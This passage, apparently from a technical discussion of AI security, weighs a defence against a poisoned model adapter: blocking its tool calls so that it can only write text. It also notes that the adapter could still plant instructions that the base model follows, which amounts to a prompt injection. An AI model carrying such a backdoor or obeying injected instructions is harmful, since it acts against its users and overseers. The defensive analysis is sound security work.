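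The poisoned adapter could then only write text. If it generated an email call, the software would not run the call. The adapter might still write instructions that the base model later read and followed, but that would be an ordinary prompt injection, and the defences that assume an honest planner would apply again. This works only if the base model is clean. It also gives up any improvement the adapter brings to tool use, so there would be little reason to install an adapter whose main purpose is calling tools.
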